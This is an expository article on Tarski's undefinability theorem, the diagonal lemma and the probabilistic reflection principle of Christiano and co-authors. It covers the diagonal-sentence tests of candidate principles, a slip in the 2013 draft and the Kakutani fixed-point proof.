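# Probabilistic truth predicates and other ways around Tarski's theorem

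## Truth predicates, the diagonal lemma and Tarski's theorem

A truth predicate for a language is a formula True(x) that holds of the true sentences of that language and of nothing else. Tarski's undefinability theorem, which Alfred Tarski published in 1933, shows that no classical language with a modest amount of arithmetic has a truth predicate for all its own sentences. Kurt Gödel had found the same result by 1931 and described it in a letter to John von Neumann, but never published it.

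Anyone who has built a formal theory of truth since then has had to give up something that Tarski's proof uses. In 2013 Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász proposed giving up exactness. On their account, a language cannot contain its own truth predicate, but it can contain a symbol for its own probability function if the symbol need only match the function to within an arbitrarily small error. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which hosted the workshop where they worked this out, called the result a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem in its *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013). Whether it is a loophole depends on exactly what the theorem rules out.

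### What a truth predicate is for

Applied to a single sentence, a truth predicate does very little. "'Snow is white' is true" adds nothing to "snow is white". It becomes useful in generalisations. Take Peano arithmetic (PA), the usual axioms for the natural numbers: some basic facts about successor, addition and multiplication, together with induction. Someone who accepts PA presumably also accepts that whatever PA proves is so. Without a truth predicate she can express this only piecemeal, by an infinite list with one entry for each sentence φ: "if PA proves φ, then φ". This list is the soundness scheme for PA. With a truth predicate one sentence is enough:

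$$\forall x\,(\mathrm{Prov}_{PA}(x) \rightarrow \mathrm{True}(x))$$

Here Prov is an arithmetical formula that holds of the theorems of PA. Logicians call this sentence the Global Reflection Principle, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Axiomatic Theories of Truth* (2005) describes it as the fullest and most natural way to express a system's soundness.

The single sentence is also stronger than the list. It implies every entry, but the entries together do not imply it, because a proof can use only finitely many of them. By Löb's theorem, PA does not prove every entry on the list, so adding the sentence to PA makes new theorems provable.

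For this to work, True has to be connected to the sentences it applies to. From "φ is true" one must be able to get φ, and the other way round. That is the T-scheme, the set of all sentences of the form

$$\mathrm{True}(\ulcorner\varphi\urcorner) \leftrightarrow \varphi$$

where ⌜φ⌝ is a name for φ. Tarski took the proof of these sentences as his test of whether a theory of truth was adequate to its subject.

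### Sentences as numbers

The language of arithmetic has names only for numbers, so to talk about sentences in it we first have to code them as numbers. Salehi (2022), in *A Reunion of Gödel, Tarski, Carnap, and Rosser*, defines a Gödel coding as a computable function that assigns a different natural number to each string of symbols. Salehi's example is a coding that Wilhelm Ackermann published in 1937. Each symbol gets an odd number (the negation sign gets 3), and the code of a string is a sum of powers of 2, one for each symbol in the string. The exponent for a symbol is the sum of its number and the numbers of all the symbols to its left, with 1 added to each number.

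Suppose the symbol 0 has number 5 and the equals sign has number 7. Then "0=0" has the code $2^6 + 2^{14} + 2^{20} = 1{,}065{,}024$. The negation of a sentence with code $n$ has the code $16(1+n)$, so "¬0=0" has the code 17,040,400. Operations on sentences, such as putting a negation sign in front, thus become calculations on numbers, which arithmetic can express. The particular numbers don't matter. The name ⌜φ⌝ is the numeral for φ's code, which is the term 1+1+⋯+1 with as many 1s as the code.

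Even Robinson arithmetic (Q), a short list of axioms for successor, addition and multiplication without induction, can represent every computable function on the natural numbers.

### The diagonal lemma

The lemma is this. For every formula F(x) with one free variable there is a sentence G such that Q proves

$$G \leftrightarrow F(\ulcorner G \urcorner).$$

So whatever property of sentences the language can express, some sentence is provably equivalent to the claim that it has that property itself.

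To prove it, consider the operation that takes a formula α(y) and substitutes the formula's own code for y. If $a$ is the code of α, the result is the sentence α($\bar a$), where $\bar a$ is the numeral for $a$. This is a computable operation on codes, so there is a formula D(y, x) that represents it in Q:

$$Q \vdash \forall x\,(D(\bar a, x) \leftrightarrow x = \ulcorner \alpha(\bar a) \urcorner) \quad \text{for every } \alpha.$$

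Given F, let B(y) be the formula $\forall x\,(D(y,x) \rightarrow F(x))$. Let $b$ be the code of B, and let G be the sentence B($\bar b$). Q then proves this chain of equivalences:

$$G \;\leftrightarrow\; \forall x\,(D(\bar b,x) \rightarrow F(x)) \;\leftrightarrow\; \forall x\,(x = \ulcorner B(\bar b)\urcorner \rightarrow F(x)) \;\leftrightarrow\; F(\ulcorner B(\bar b) \urcorner)$$

The first step uses the definition of B, the next the property of D, and the last follows by logic alone. Since B($\bar b$) is G, the right-hand end is F(⌜G⌝), which completes the proof.

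People tend to find this correct but unsatisfying. Salehi (2020), *Tarski's Undefinability Theorem and Diagonal Lemma*, collects complaints from logicians, among them Vann McGee's remark that the lemma has "a rabbit-out-of-a-hat quality for everyone". It may help to notice that G contains the code of the shorter formula B, plus instructions for computing G's own code from it. G does not contain its own code, and under a coding like Ackermann's it could not, since the numeral would be longer than the whole sentence.

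### Tarski's theorem in two forms

When F(x) is ¬True(x), the lemma gives a sentence λ that is provably equivalent to ¬True(⌜λ⌝). This is the liar sentence, the formal version of "this sentence is not true". It needs no pronoun like "this" because the arithmetic coding of sentences provides the self-reference.

The semantic form of the theorem is that no arithmetical formula defines the set of codes of arithmetical sentences true in ℕ, the standard natural numbers. Suppose some formula Γ(x) did define it. Then Γ(⌜θ⌝) ↔ θ would hold in ℕ for every sentence θ. Applying the diagonal lemma to ¬Γ(x) gives a sentence λ such that Q proves λ ↔ ¬Γ(⌜λ⌝). Everything Q proves is true in ℕ, so this biconditional holds there, and so does Γ(⌜λ⌝) ↔ λ. Then λ is true in ℕ exactly when it is not true in ℕ, which is impossible.

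Gödel's first incompleteness theorem follows almost immediately from Tarski's theorem. The formula Prov defines the set of theorems of PA in arithmetic, but no arithmetical formula defines the set of truths. So the two sets differ, and if PA proves only truths, then some truths are not provable in PA.

The semantic form leaves one hope open. Perhaps nobody can define truth from addition and multiplication, but one might add True as a brand-new primitive symbol and write down axioms for it. The syntactic form closes this off. *Let T be a classical theory that includes Q, in a language with a formula True(x). If T proves the T-scheme for every sentence of its own language, T is inconsistent.* The proof, inside T:

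1. λ ↔ ¬True(⌜λ⌝), by the diagonal lemma. This needs enough arithmetic to carry out the coding and the substitution.
2. True(⌜λ⌝) ↔ λ, by the T-scheme. This needs the scheme to be *full*, with no sentence left out, and it needs True to *reach its own language*, because λ contains the symbol True.
3. λ ↔ ¬λ, from lines 1 and 2.
4. Contradiction, by *classical logic*.

Tarski's theorem can also be proved without the liar. Salehi outlines such a proof, following earlier authors. If the language could define truth, it could also define "the number y is definable by a formula with fewer than z symbols", and therefore "u is the least number not definable by a formula with fewer than v symbols". Let ℓ be the length of that last formula. Setting v to 6ℓ gives a formula that, by Salehi's count, has 24 + 5ℓ symbols, which is less than 6ℓ. But this formula defines a number that, by construction, no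 formula with fewer than 6ℓ symbols can define. This is Berry's paradox. Because it contains no sentence equivalent to the denial of its own truth, it is a useful test of any proposal that deals with the liar by banning sentences of a certain form.

### What the proof needs

Each assumption in those four lines is a place where someone can get off.

Almost nobody wants to give up the arithmetic in line 1, but Salehi's 2022 paper contains an example of what happens without it. He takes a language with addition, order and a function that maps the code of a sentence to the code of its negation, but without multiplication. By a theorem of Mojżesz Presburger, truth in this structure is decidable, meaning that an algorithm can settle every sentence. One can therefore use the algorithm to choose a new coding that gives true sentences even codes and false sentences odd codes. The formula "x is even"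 is then a truth predicate for the whole language and satisfies the T-scheme. This coding requires computing truth in advance, which no algorithm can do once the language includes multiplication. This is why statements of Tarski's theorem include the phrase "sufficiently expressive".

Tarski restricted the sentences that a truth predicate covers by using a hierarchy of languages. The bottom language, for example that of arithmetic, has no truth predicate. The next one up, its metalanguage, adds a predicate True₀ that covers only the sentences of the bottom language. A third language adds True₁, which covers the sentences of the second, and so on. Logicians call such predicates typed. The liar sentence λ for True₀ still exists, but it belongs to the second language, so line 2 is not available for it. If the axioms include the fact that True₀ holds only of arithmetical sentences, the theory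 proves λ without contradiction, because λ is not arithmetical, so True₀ does not hold of it, and this is equivalent to λ.

The strength of a typed truth theory depends on its axioms. PA plus the T-scheme for arithmetical sentences proves no new arithmetic. PA plus axioms for how truth passes through "and", "not", "every" and so on, with induction extended to formulas that contain the truth predicate, proves the global soundness sentence for PA, which states that all of PA's theorems are true. It therefore proves PA's consistency, which Gödel showed PA cannot prove by itself. However, each theory's soundness can be expressed only at the next level. The second language can express that everything the first theory proves is true, but expressing this for the second theory requires the third language. The English word "true" is also not divided into levels, which is one reason philosophers have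 kept looking for a type-free predicate, one that applies to sentences containing that same predicate.

Someone who wants type-free truth and classical logic has to weaken the T-scheme itself. The obvious idea is to keep every instance except the ones that cause trouble. Bolander, in *Restricted truth predicates in first-order logic*, studies exactly this, asking for which sets of sentences one can add the T-scheme safely to any theory. But "drop only the bad instances" does not pick out a theory. McGee showed in 1992 that there are uncountably many maximal sets of T-scheme sentences consistent with PA. Worse, individual instances that look innocent can carry arbitrary arithmetical content. Take any arithmetical sentence A and use the diagonal lemma to find a γ equivalent to "True(⌜γ⌝) ↔ A". The T-scheme sentence for γ is then equivalent to

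$$\mathrm{True}(\ulcorner\gamma\urcorner) \leftrightarrow (\mathrm{True}(\ulcorner\gamma\urcorner) \leftrightarrow A),$$

and this is classically equivalent to A. If A is a falsehood that PA happens not to refute, a perfectly consistent instance of the T-scheme proves it. So consistency alone is a poor test of a restricted scheme. Safer restrictions exist. If one keeps only the instances in which True occurs under an even number of negations, the resulting theory proves no arithmetical falsehoods, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

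The remaining assumption is classical logic. Declining to call the liar true or false is not enough to avoid paradox, because Curry's paradox, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Reference and Paradox* (2008) sets it out, uses neither negation nor the law that every sentence is either true or false. Let C be equivalent to "if C is true, then A", where A is any sentence, however absurd. Suppose C is true. Then "if C is true, then A" holds, and since we supposed that C is true, A follows. This proves "if C is true, then A" without the supposition. That sentence is equivalent to C, so C is true, and therefore A. The argument uses the assumption that C is true twice and then discharges it, and the derivation of a contradiction from λ ↔ ¬λ can be run the same way. A logic that lets True obey something like the full T-scheme therefore has to change its conditional or restrict the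 reuse of assumptions.

### Models, measures, and two things called probability

Most of the constructions that get around Tarski's theorem are consistent, and the remaining question is usually what they are consistent *with*. Stating this question requires a few notions from model theory.

A model of a theory is a structure in which all the theory's axioms hold. The standard model of arithmetic is ℕ. A nonstandard model also contains elements larger than every ordinary number. We can construct one by adding to PA a new constant c and the axioms c > 0, c > 1, c > 2 and so on. Any finite selection of these axioms holds in ℕ if c names a large enough number. The compactness theorem says that a theory has a model if every finite part of it does, so the full theory has a model, and in it c exceeds every ordinary number. The fraction 1/c is then an infinitesimal, meaning that it is positive but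 smaller than 1/n for every ordinary positive n. Two quantities in such a model can therefore differ by less than every ordinary positive fraction.

A theory is ω-inconsistent if, for some formula F, it proves F(0), F(1), F(2) and so on for every number, and also proves that some number lacks F. One example is PA together with the sentence "PA is inconsistent". Given that PA is consistent, this theory proves of each number that it does not code a PA-proof of 0=1, since that takes only a finite check, but it also proves that some number does. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, the theory is nonetheless consistent. It therefore has models, but ℕ is not one of them, and the supposed proof of 0=1 has a nonstandard code. Theories of truth can have the same problem. Albert Visser studied an inverted hierarchy in which each truth predicate covers only sentences whose truth predicates are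 all further down an endless chain. The T-scheme sentences for this hierarchy are consistent with PA, but no standard model satisfies them.

Probability enters when one considers many models at once. A coherent distribution is an assignment P of numbers to sentences that comes from a probability measure $m$ over models. In the form that Campbell-Moore (2016), in *Self-Referential Probability*, gives it,

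$$P(\varphi) = m\{M : M \models \varphi\},$$

so the probability of a sentence is the total weight of the models in which it holds. Put weight 0.9 on ℕ and 0.1 on a model of "PA + PA is inconsistent". Then P gives 1 to every theorem of PA, 0 to 0=1, and 0.9 to the sentence "PA is consistent". An assignment of 0.7 to some φ and 0.4 to ¬φ is not coherent, because each model makes exactly one of the two true and the weights have to add up to 1. If all the weight sits on a single model, P takes only the values 0 and 1 and coincides with truth in that model. Truth is thus the extreme case of a coherent distribution, and Tarski's theorem is a fact about that case.

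Now let the language contain a symbol Pr that is meant to stand for P. P is a function from sentences to numbers, described from outside the language, while Pr is a symbol that each model interprets in its own way. Confusing the two makes it easy to misjudge results in this area. (Campbell-Moore's thesis uses a capital P for the symbol and a small p for the function.) Coherence alone does not make Pr match P. For example, suppose every model with positive weight interprets Pr so that Pr(⌜0=1⌝) = 0.9. P is still coherent and P(0=1) = 0, but P gives probability 1 to the sentence "Pr(⌜0=1⌝) = 0.9", which is false if Pr is read as P.

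Christiano and his co-authors relate P to the symbol Pr by a condition called outer reflection, which requires that whenever P(φ) lies strictly between two rationals a and b, P gives probability 1 to the sentence "Pr(⌜φ⌝) lies strictly between a and b". This does not make P definable in the language. A commenter on the post *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* objected on this ground and suspected that the construction covertly relies on a metalanguage. The commenter is right about definability, which is a reason to doubt MIRI's description of the result as a "definition of truth". It is a weaker objection to the more modest claim that a language can contain a symbol for its own probability function. That claim depends on whether the probabilities P assigns to sentences about Pr agree with P, which one can ask whether or not arithmetic can define P.

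### The ways around

The table lists the main routes by the assumption each one gives up. The best-known type-free route is Kripke's partial truth, in which some sentences have no truth value. The 2013 paper objects that the language has no predicate for these sentences and that there is no bound on how many of them there are.

| Route | What it gives up | What becomes of the liar sentence |
|---|---|---|
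| Hierarchy of languages | A predicate that reaches its own language | It falls outside the predicate's range; the next language up can call it true |
| Partial truth | Classical logic for sentences about truth | It has no truth value |
| Weaker classical axioms | The full T-scheme | It exists, but the theory does not prove its T-scheme sentence |
| Degrees of truth | Classical logic, with its two truth values | It is true to degree 1/2 |
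| Probability, with reflection to within a small error | Truth as the notion described, and exact self-description | Its counterpart, equivalent to "my probability is below 1/2", gets probability 1/2 |

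## Testing whether a probability function can describe itself

No paradox arises if nothing ties the symbol Pr to the function P. Abram Demski, an AI researcher, once thought he had a liar-style refutation of a theory in which sentences can mention their own probabilities. Matthias Heger showed him the flaw, as Demski recounts in a mailing-list post, *self-referential probability theory* (2009). The theory had no counterpart of the T-scheme, so one could not infer "X has probability 1" from a sentence X, or "X has probability 0" from not-X.

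Adding a principle that ties Pr to P can bring back the paradox. A stronger principle makes Pr a better description of P, but it also makes it more likely that no P satisfies the principle. A short test can refute the most natural candidate principles.

### The test

Throughout, P is coherent and gives probability 1 to every theorem of a base theory T. T contains enough arithmetic for the diagonal lemma and enough about the rational numbers to compare them.

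Coherence alone rules out a suggestion from a commenter on *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, which was to give probability 1 to whatever T proves, 0 to whatever T refutes, and 1/2 to everything else. Let T be ZF, the usual axioms of set theory without the axiom of choice. If ZF is consistent, it neither proves nor refutes any of the following: choice fails; choice holds and the continuum hypothesis fails; choice and the continuum hypothesis both hold. Exactly one of these holds in each model, so their probabilities should sum to 1, but the suggestion gives each 1/2, for a total of 3/2.

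For a coherent P, the test goes like this:

1. Write down the proposed principle, including which sentences it covers.
2. Pick a rational number p strictly between 0 and 1. Use the diagonal lemma to build a sentence G such that T proves G ↔ Pr(⌜G⌝) < p.
3. Go through the values that P(G) could have. For each one, work out what the principle implies about the probability of "Pr(⌜G⌝) < p".

G is a probabilistic liar. Because T proves the biconditional, G and "Pr(⌜G⌝) < p" hold in the same models, apart from models with total weight 0. So whatever the principle is,

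$$P(G) = P(\mathrm{Pr}(\ulcorner G\urcorner) < p).$$

A value for P(G) passes the test if the right-hand side can equal it under the principle. If no value passes, no P satisfies the principle.

*Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* gives a version addressed to a person: "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." If you assign it 29%, it is true and you should have believed it, but if you assign it 30% or more, it is false and you should not have.

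### Exact reflection

The obvious principle to try first is exact: if P(φ) = c, then P gives probability 1 to the sentence "Pr(⌜φ⌝) = c". Let c = P(G).

- **If c < p**, P gives probability 1 to "Pr(⌜G⌝) = c". This sentence implies "Pr(⌜G⌝) < p", which therefore also has probability 1. So P(G) = 1, which is not below p.
- **If c ≥ p**, P again gives probability 1 to "Pr(⌜G⌝) = c", which now implies that Pr(⌜G⌝) is not below p. So P(G) = 0, which is below p.

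Every value fails, so exact reflection is impossible.

The middle step in each case, from "equals c" to "is below p" or its denial, is easy to skip. A commenter on the 2013 draft complained that its refutation skipped this step by applying the principle directly to "Pr(⌜G⌝) < 1", although the principle covered only sentences of the form "Pr(⌜φ⌝) = c". The conclusion was still right. Coherence supplies the missing step, because a sentence that follows from a sentence with probability 1 also has probability 1.

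Weakening the principle so that it applies only to certainty doesn't always help. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) adds the weaker principle, "if φ has probability 1, then it has probability 1 that φ has probability 1", as an axiom to a formal theory of probability and derives a contradiction from the sentence "I do not have probability 1".

The way exact reflection is stated also causes a problem. The sentence "Pr(⌜φ⌝) = c" needs a name for c, and a countable language can name every rational number but not every real number. So the natural way to state a principle that covers every possible value of P(φ) is to use intervals with rational endpoints, and then it matters whether the intervals include their endpoints.

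### Closed and half-open intervals

Under the closed version, if a ≤ P(φ) ≤ b, then P gives probability 1 to "a ≤ Pr(⌜φ⌝) ≤ b". Although this only locates Pr(⌜φ⌝) within a range, it implies exact reflection whenever P(φ) is a rational number c. Since c lies in both [−1, c] and [c, 2], the principle applies to both intervals, and P gives probability 1 to "Pr(⌜φ⌝) ≤ c" and to "Pr(⌜φ⌝) ≥ c". By coherence, P gives probability 1 to their conjunction, and therefore to "Pr(⌜φ⌝) = c".

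For rational values, then, the closed version implies exact reflection, which G refutes in the same way. The closed version also fails if P(G) is irrational. In that case P(G) differs from p, so some closed interval with rational endpoints contains P(G) and lies entirely on one side of p. P then assigns "Pr(⌜G⌝) < p" probability 1 or 0, depending on the side, and neither equals the irrational P(G).

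In the comments on *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, someone asked whether closed intervals might allow a two-way principle. The reply was "We tried closed intervals a fair bit, no luck so far." These attempts failed because a two-way closed principle would include the one-way principle that G refutes, as shown above.

Half-open intervals show why it isn't enough to run the test on a single sentence. Suppose the intervals include their upper endpoint but not their lower one. The value P(G) = p survives, because all we get is that Pr(⌜G⌝) is at most p, which leaves open whether it is below p. Now build a sentence G′ equivalent to "Pr(⌜G′⌝) ≤ p" instead:

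- If P(G′) = p, then P gives probability 1 to "Pr(⌜G′⌝) ≤ p", so P(G′) = 1.
- If P(G′) < p, the same thing happens.
- If P(G′) > p, then P gives probability 1 to "Pr(⌜G′⌝) > p", so P(G′) = 0.

Every value fails. Intervals that include only their lower endpoint fail on the original G. Anyone testing a new principle should therefore try both the liar with "<" and the one with "≤".

### Open intervals

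Under the remaining principle, outer reflection, if a < P(φ) < b, then P gives probability 1 to "a < Pr(⌜φ⌝) < b". The endpoints a and b may lie outside [0, 1], so the principle also covers sentences with probability exactly 0 or 1.

Running the test on G:

- **If P(G) < p**, use the interval from −1 to p. P gives probability 1 to "Pr(⌜G⌝) < p", so P(G) = 1, a contradiction.
- **If P(G) > p**, use the interval from p to 2. P gives probability 1 to "Pr(⌜G⌝) > p", so P(G) = 0, a contradiction.
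- **If P(G) = p**, every open interval that contains p also contains numbers on both sides of p. However narrow the interval, the fact that Pr(⌜G⌝) lies in it does not settle whether Pr(⌜G⌝) is below p.

So the argument stops at P(G) = p. The identity from the test still has to hold, so P must give "Pr(⌜G⌝) < p" probability exactly p. With p = 0.3, Pr(⌜G⌝) is slightly below 0.3 in models with total weight 0.3, and at 0.3 or slightly above in the rest. For each n, P gives probability 1 to the sentence that Pr(⌜G⌝) is within 1/n of 0.3. There are only countably many of these sentences, so the models in which all of them hold have total weight 1. In those where Pr(⌜G⌝) is below 0.3, the difference is infinitesimal, so these models are nonstandard.

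By the same reasoning, assigning probability p to the liar with "≤" is also consistent with the principle. This does not prove that a suitable P exists, because one function has to satisfy the principle for every sentence at once, including sentences that refer to each other's probabilities. Christiano and his co-authors used a fixed-point theorem to prove that such a function exists.

### Does a one-way arrow have any force?

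Outer reflection goes only from a fact about P to a sentence about Pr. When the draft appeared, Demski objected that theories of truth can already satisfy one-way principles like this. If a theory keeps only the half of the T-scheme that goes from φ to "φ is true", its truth predicate can apply to too many sentences, including both a sentence and its negation. Demski asked what would stop someone from giving probability 1 to *every* sentence of the form "a < Pr(⌜φ⌝) < b", which would satisfy the principle trivially.

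Christiano replied that coherence prevents "Pr(⌜φ⌝) < 0.4" and "Pr(⌜φ⌝) > 0.6" from both having probability 1. Pr is a function symbol, so Pr(⌜φ⌝) has exactly one value in each model, and the two sentences cannot hold in the same model. A truth predicate has no such limit, because logic alone does not prevent it from holding of both φ and ¬φ.

Outer reflection is enough to prove a form of its converse: *if P gives positive probability to "a ≤ Pr(⌜φ⌝) ≤ b", then a ≤ P(φ) ≤ b.* To prove this, suppose P(φ) < a. Outer reflection, applied to an open interval that contains P(φ) and has a as its upper end, gives probability 1 to "Pr(⌜φ⌝) < a", so "a ≤ Pr(⌜φ⌝) ≤ b" has probability 0. If P(φ) > b, the same argument works with an open interval that starts at b.

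The Alignment Forum post *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* treats this converse as an equivalent form of outer reflection. Deriving outer reflection from the converse requires P to give probability 1 to "Pr(⌜φ⌝) lies between 0 and 1". Suppose it does, and that a < P(φ) < b. If "Pr(⌜φ⌝) ≤ a" had positive probability, so would "0 ≤ Pr(⌜φ⌝) ≤ a", and the converse would give P(φ) ≤ a, contradicting a < P(φ). By the same reasoning, "Pr(⌜φ⌝) ≥ b" has probability 0.

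Demski found it strange that the converse needs only *positive* probability. It is less strange when one puts the two forms together and asks what probability P can give to "a ≤ Pr(⌜φ⌝) ≤ b":

| Position of P(φ) | Probability of "a ≤ Pr(⌜φ⌝) ≤ b" |
|---|---|
| Strictly between a and b | 1 |
| Below a or above b | 0 |
| Equal to a or to b | Outer reflection doesn't settle it |

P can give an intermediate probability to a sentence that places P(φ) in a given interval only if P(φ) equals one of the interval's endpoints. In every other case, the one-way implication forces the probability to be 0 or 1.

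Demski next suggested a neater converse, with strict inequalities on both sides: if P gives probability 1 to "a < Pr(⌜φ⌝) < b", then a < P(φ) < b. Christiano pointed out that P(φ) could still equal a or b. The probabilistic liar with p = 1 is an example. Let H be equivalent to "Pr(⌜H⌝) < 1". If P(H) were below 1, outer reflection would give probability 1 to "Pr(⌜H⌝) < 1", and so to H, which is a contradiction. So P(H) = 1. But then the equivalent sentence "Pr(⌜H⌝) < 1" also has probability 1, although P(H) is not below 1. So no coherent P can satisfy the open-interval principle in both directions.

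In Christiano's summary, the system affirms too many strict inequalities and too few weak ones. H is an example of the first problem. The liar G with p = 0.3 is an example of the second, because P(G) is at least 0.3 but "Pr(⌜G⌝) ≥ 0.3" gets only probability 0.7. Christiano would have preferred exact statements but accepted the limitation, noting that when programming he never relies on exact comparisons between floating-point numbers. The commenter who had asked about closed intervals worried that the result might be weaker than necessary. H partly answers this worry by showing that no proof can add the strict converse.

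### A slip in the first draft

All of this depends on the principle applying to sentences like G, which it did not in the first draft. L is the original language, for example that of arithmetic, and L′ is L with the symbol Pr added. The main theorem in that draft stated that some coherent P satisfies outer reflection for every sentence φ of L, when it should have covered every sentence of L′.

A commenter noticed that the theorem as stated is trivial, because a P with only the values 0 and 1 satisfies it. To construct such a P, we can choose a model of T and give each sentence of L probability 1 if it holds in the model and 0 if it doesn't. We then interpret Pr so that it returns those same values for the codes of sentences of L, and 0 for everything else. On L, Pr matches P, and even exact reflection holds. But this Pr is just a typed truth predicate, the first level of Tarski's hierarchy.

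The liar sentence G with p = 1/2 contains the symbol Pr, so its code falls under "everything else" and Pr(⌜G⌝) = 0 in this model. Since 0 is less than 1/2, G holds in the model and P(G) = 1. Pr(⌜G⌝) therefore differs from P(G) by 1, the largest possible error, but the principle doesn't cover G.

Once the principle covers L′, this P fails immediately. P(G) = 1 requires "Pr(⌜G⌝) > 1/2" to have probability 1, which makes P(G) = 0, and P(G) = 0 leads back to P(G) = 1 in the same way. Every other function with only the values 0 and 1 fails too, by Tarski's theorem itself. Suppose such a function satisfied outer reflection for all of L′. For each φ with probability 1, "Pr(⌜φ⌝) > 1/2" would have probability 1, and for each φ with probability 0, "Pr(⌜φ⌝) < 1/2" would. Either way, the biconditional

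$$\mathrm{Pr}(\ulcorner\varphi\urcorner) > \tfrac{1}{2} \;\leftrightarrow\; \varphi$$

would have probability 1. The sentences with probability 1 would then form a consistent theory that contains the T-scheme for its whole language, with "Pr(x) > 1/2" as the truth predicate.

Readers can therefore quickly check a claimed result by looking for a function that takes only the values 0 and 1 and satisfies the stated principle. If one exists, the principle either leaves out some sentences that contain Pr or is too weak to make Pr distinguish sentences with probability 1 from sentences with probability 0. It also helps to check whether the quantifier over φ ranges over the liar from step 2 of the test.

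The mistake was only in the wording. The proof already covered L′, and Christiano said that the statement was missing a prime mark. The same commenter noticed that the slip also affected the draft's refutation of exact reflection, which applied the principle to a diagonal sentence containing Pr. The principle as printed did not cover that sentence.

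## Proving that a reflectively consistent distribution exists

Christiano and his co-authors proved that a single distribution can satisfy outer reflection for every sentence of L′ at once:

*Let L be a countable language, and let T be a consistent theory in L that can code sentences as numbers and proves the usual facts about the rationals. Let L′ be L with the new symbol Pr. Then some coherent distribution P over the sentences of L′ gives probability 1 to every axiom of T and satisfies outer reflection for every sentence of L′.*

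T only has to be consistent, so PA together with "PA is inconsistent" would do. None of T's axioms may contain Pr.

The proof starts from the fact that one distribution can easily describe another correctly. For each candidate P, it considers the set of all distributions Q that give probability 1 to every true open-interval statement about P. A fixed-point theorem then shows that some P belongs to its own set, which makes that P reflectively consistent.

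Christiano brought this idea to a week-long MIRI workshop on mathematical systems that an AI could use to trust its successors. As Yudkowsky recounts in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, the four of them spent the week proving that one version after another was impossible or would not help a self-modifying AI. They found a version that seemed to work a day after the workshop was due to end. When the draft went online in March 2013, it drew interest from the mathematicians John Baez and Timothy Gowers, and Baez wrote about it on Google+ and then at more length on his blog. One commenter, who had never expected MIRI to produce anything scientifically noteworthy, admired the mathematics but could not see that it mattered for AI safety. In October Christiano presented the work at Harvard, and MIRI's *Probabilistic Metamathematics and the Definability of Truth* (2013) includes a video of the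 talk. Readers also found several gaps in the draft besides the missing prime mark, all of them repairable.

### One sentence, one dimension

Consider the liar sentence G with p = 0.3, ignoring every other sentence for now, and let x = P(G). Suppose that Q, which may differ from P, gives probability 1 to every true open-interval statement about P. What values can Q(G) take?

By the same reasoning as in the test of open intervals, Q(G) is 1 if x < 0.3 and 0 if x > 0.3. If x = 0.3, Q can split its weight in any proportion between models where Pr(⌜G⌝) is slightly below 0.3 and models where it isn't, so Q(G) can be anything from 0 to 1.

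Writing F(x) for the set of possible values of Q(G):

$$F(x) = \begin{cases} \{1\} & \text{if } x < 0.3 \\ [0,1] & \text{if } x = 0.3 \\ \{0\} & \text{if } x > 0.3 \end{cases}$$

F is a set-valued function, so a fixed point of F is an x that belongs to F(x). The graph of F runs along the top of the unit square as far as 0.3, drops vertically to the bottom, and runs along the bottom to 1. The diagonal of the square, where output equals input, meets the graph only at (0.3, 0.3), so 0.3 is the only fixed point.

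Shizuo Kakutani's theorem of 1941 gives conditions under which a set-valued function has a fixed point. Let K be a nonempty, convex and compact set in n-dimensional space. Convex means that K contains the line segment between any two of its points. Compact, for the sets in this proof, means that every sequence in K has a subsequence that converges to a point of K. Let F assign to each x in K a nonempty convex subset of K, and suppose F has a closed graph, which means that y is in F(x) whenever $x_n \to x$, $y_n \to y$, and $y_n$ is in $F(x_n)$ for every n. Then F has a fixed point, which is a point x in K that belongs to F(x).

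The picture shows why this works in one dimension. An ordinary function that jumps from 1 down to 0 at x = 0.3 can skip over the diagonal. But if the graph is closed, F(0.3) has to contain 1, because points (x, 1) approach (0.3, 1) from the left, and 0, because points (x, 0) approach (0.3, 0) from the right. Since F(0.3) is convex, it also contains everything in between, including 0.3. Without compactness, the fixed point may lie just outside the set. For example, (x+1)/2 maps [0, 1) into itself, but its only fixed point is 1.

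If probabilities could only be 0 or 1, the map would send 0 to 1 and 1 to 0 and so have no fixed point, which is the ordinary liar paradox.

In the full proof, the points are whole distributions, with one coordinate for every sentence of L′.

### Turning coherence into equations

To use a fixed-point theorem, we need to know that a limit of coherent distributions is coherent. This is hard to see from the definition, in which P comes from some measure over models, so the proof first replaces the definition with a few equations between values of P.

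The list in the draft, as So8res's *Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"* reproduces it, has three conditions:

- P(φ) = P(φ ∧ ψ) + P(φ ∧ ¬ψ) for all φ and ψ;
- P(φ) = 1 if φ is a tautology, which here means a sentence that holds in every model;
- P(φ) = 0 if φ is a contradiction.

Every coherent P satisfies these conditions. The draft also claimed the converse, that every P satisfying them is coherent. Readers tried to derive P(p ∧ q) = P(q ∧ p), which holds for any coherent P, and couldn't, because nothing in the list allows one to swap the order of two conjuncts.

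The addition rule P(φ) = P(φ ∧ ψ) + P(φ ∧ ¬ψ), even with tautologies assigned 1 and contradictions 0, doesn't imply that logically equivalent sentences get the same probability. For a counterexample, let p and q be distinct sentences that aren't conjunctions, M a model in which both hold, and N a model in which neither does. The leftmost conjunct of a string of conjunctions is the sentence at its far left, and a sentence that isn't a conjunction is its own leftmost conjunct. If φ's leftmost conjunct is p, let P(φ) be 1 if φ holds in M and 0 if it doesn't. Otherwise, define P(φ) the same way using N. The sentences φ, φ ∧ ψ and φ ∧ ¬ψ have the same leftmost conjunct, so all three are evaluated in the same model and the addition rule holds. Tautologies get 1 and contradictions get 0. But P(p ∧ q) = 1 and P(q ∧ p) = 0, although the two sentences are equivalent.

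The simplest repair is to add the condition that logically equivalent sentences get equal values. The condition on contradictions is then redundant, as Baez had thought it was from the start. If q is a contradiction, then q ∧ q and q ∧ ¬q are both equivalent to q, so the addition rule gives P(q) = P(q) + P(q), and P(q) = 0. A commenter found a more economical repair, which is to swap the order in one term of the addition rule:

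$$P(\varphi) = P(\varphi \wedge \psi) + P(\neg\psi \wedge \varphi)$$

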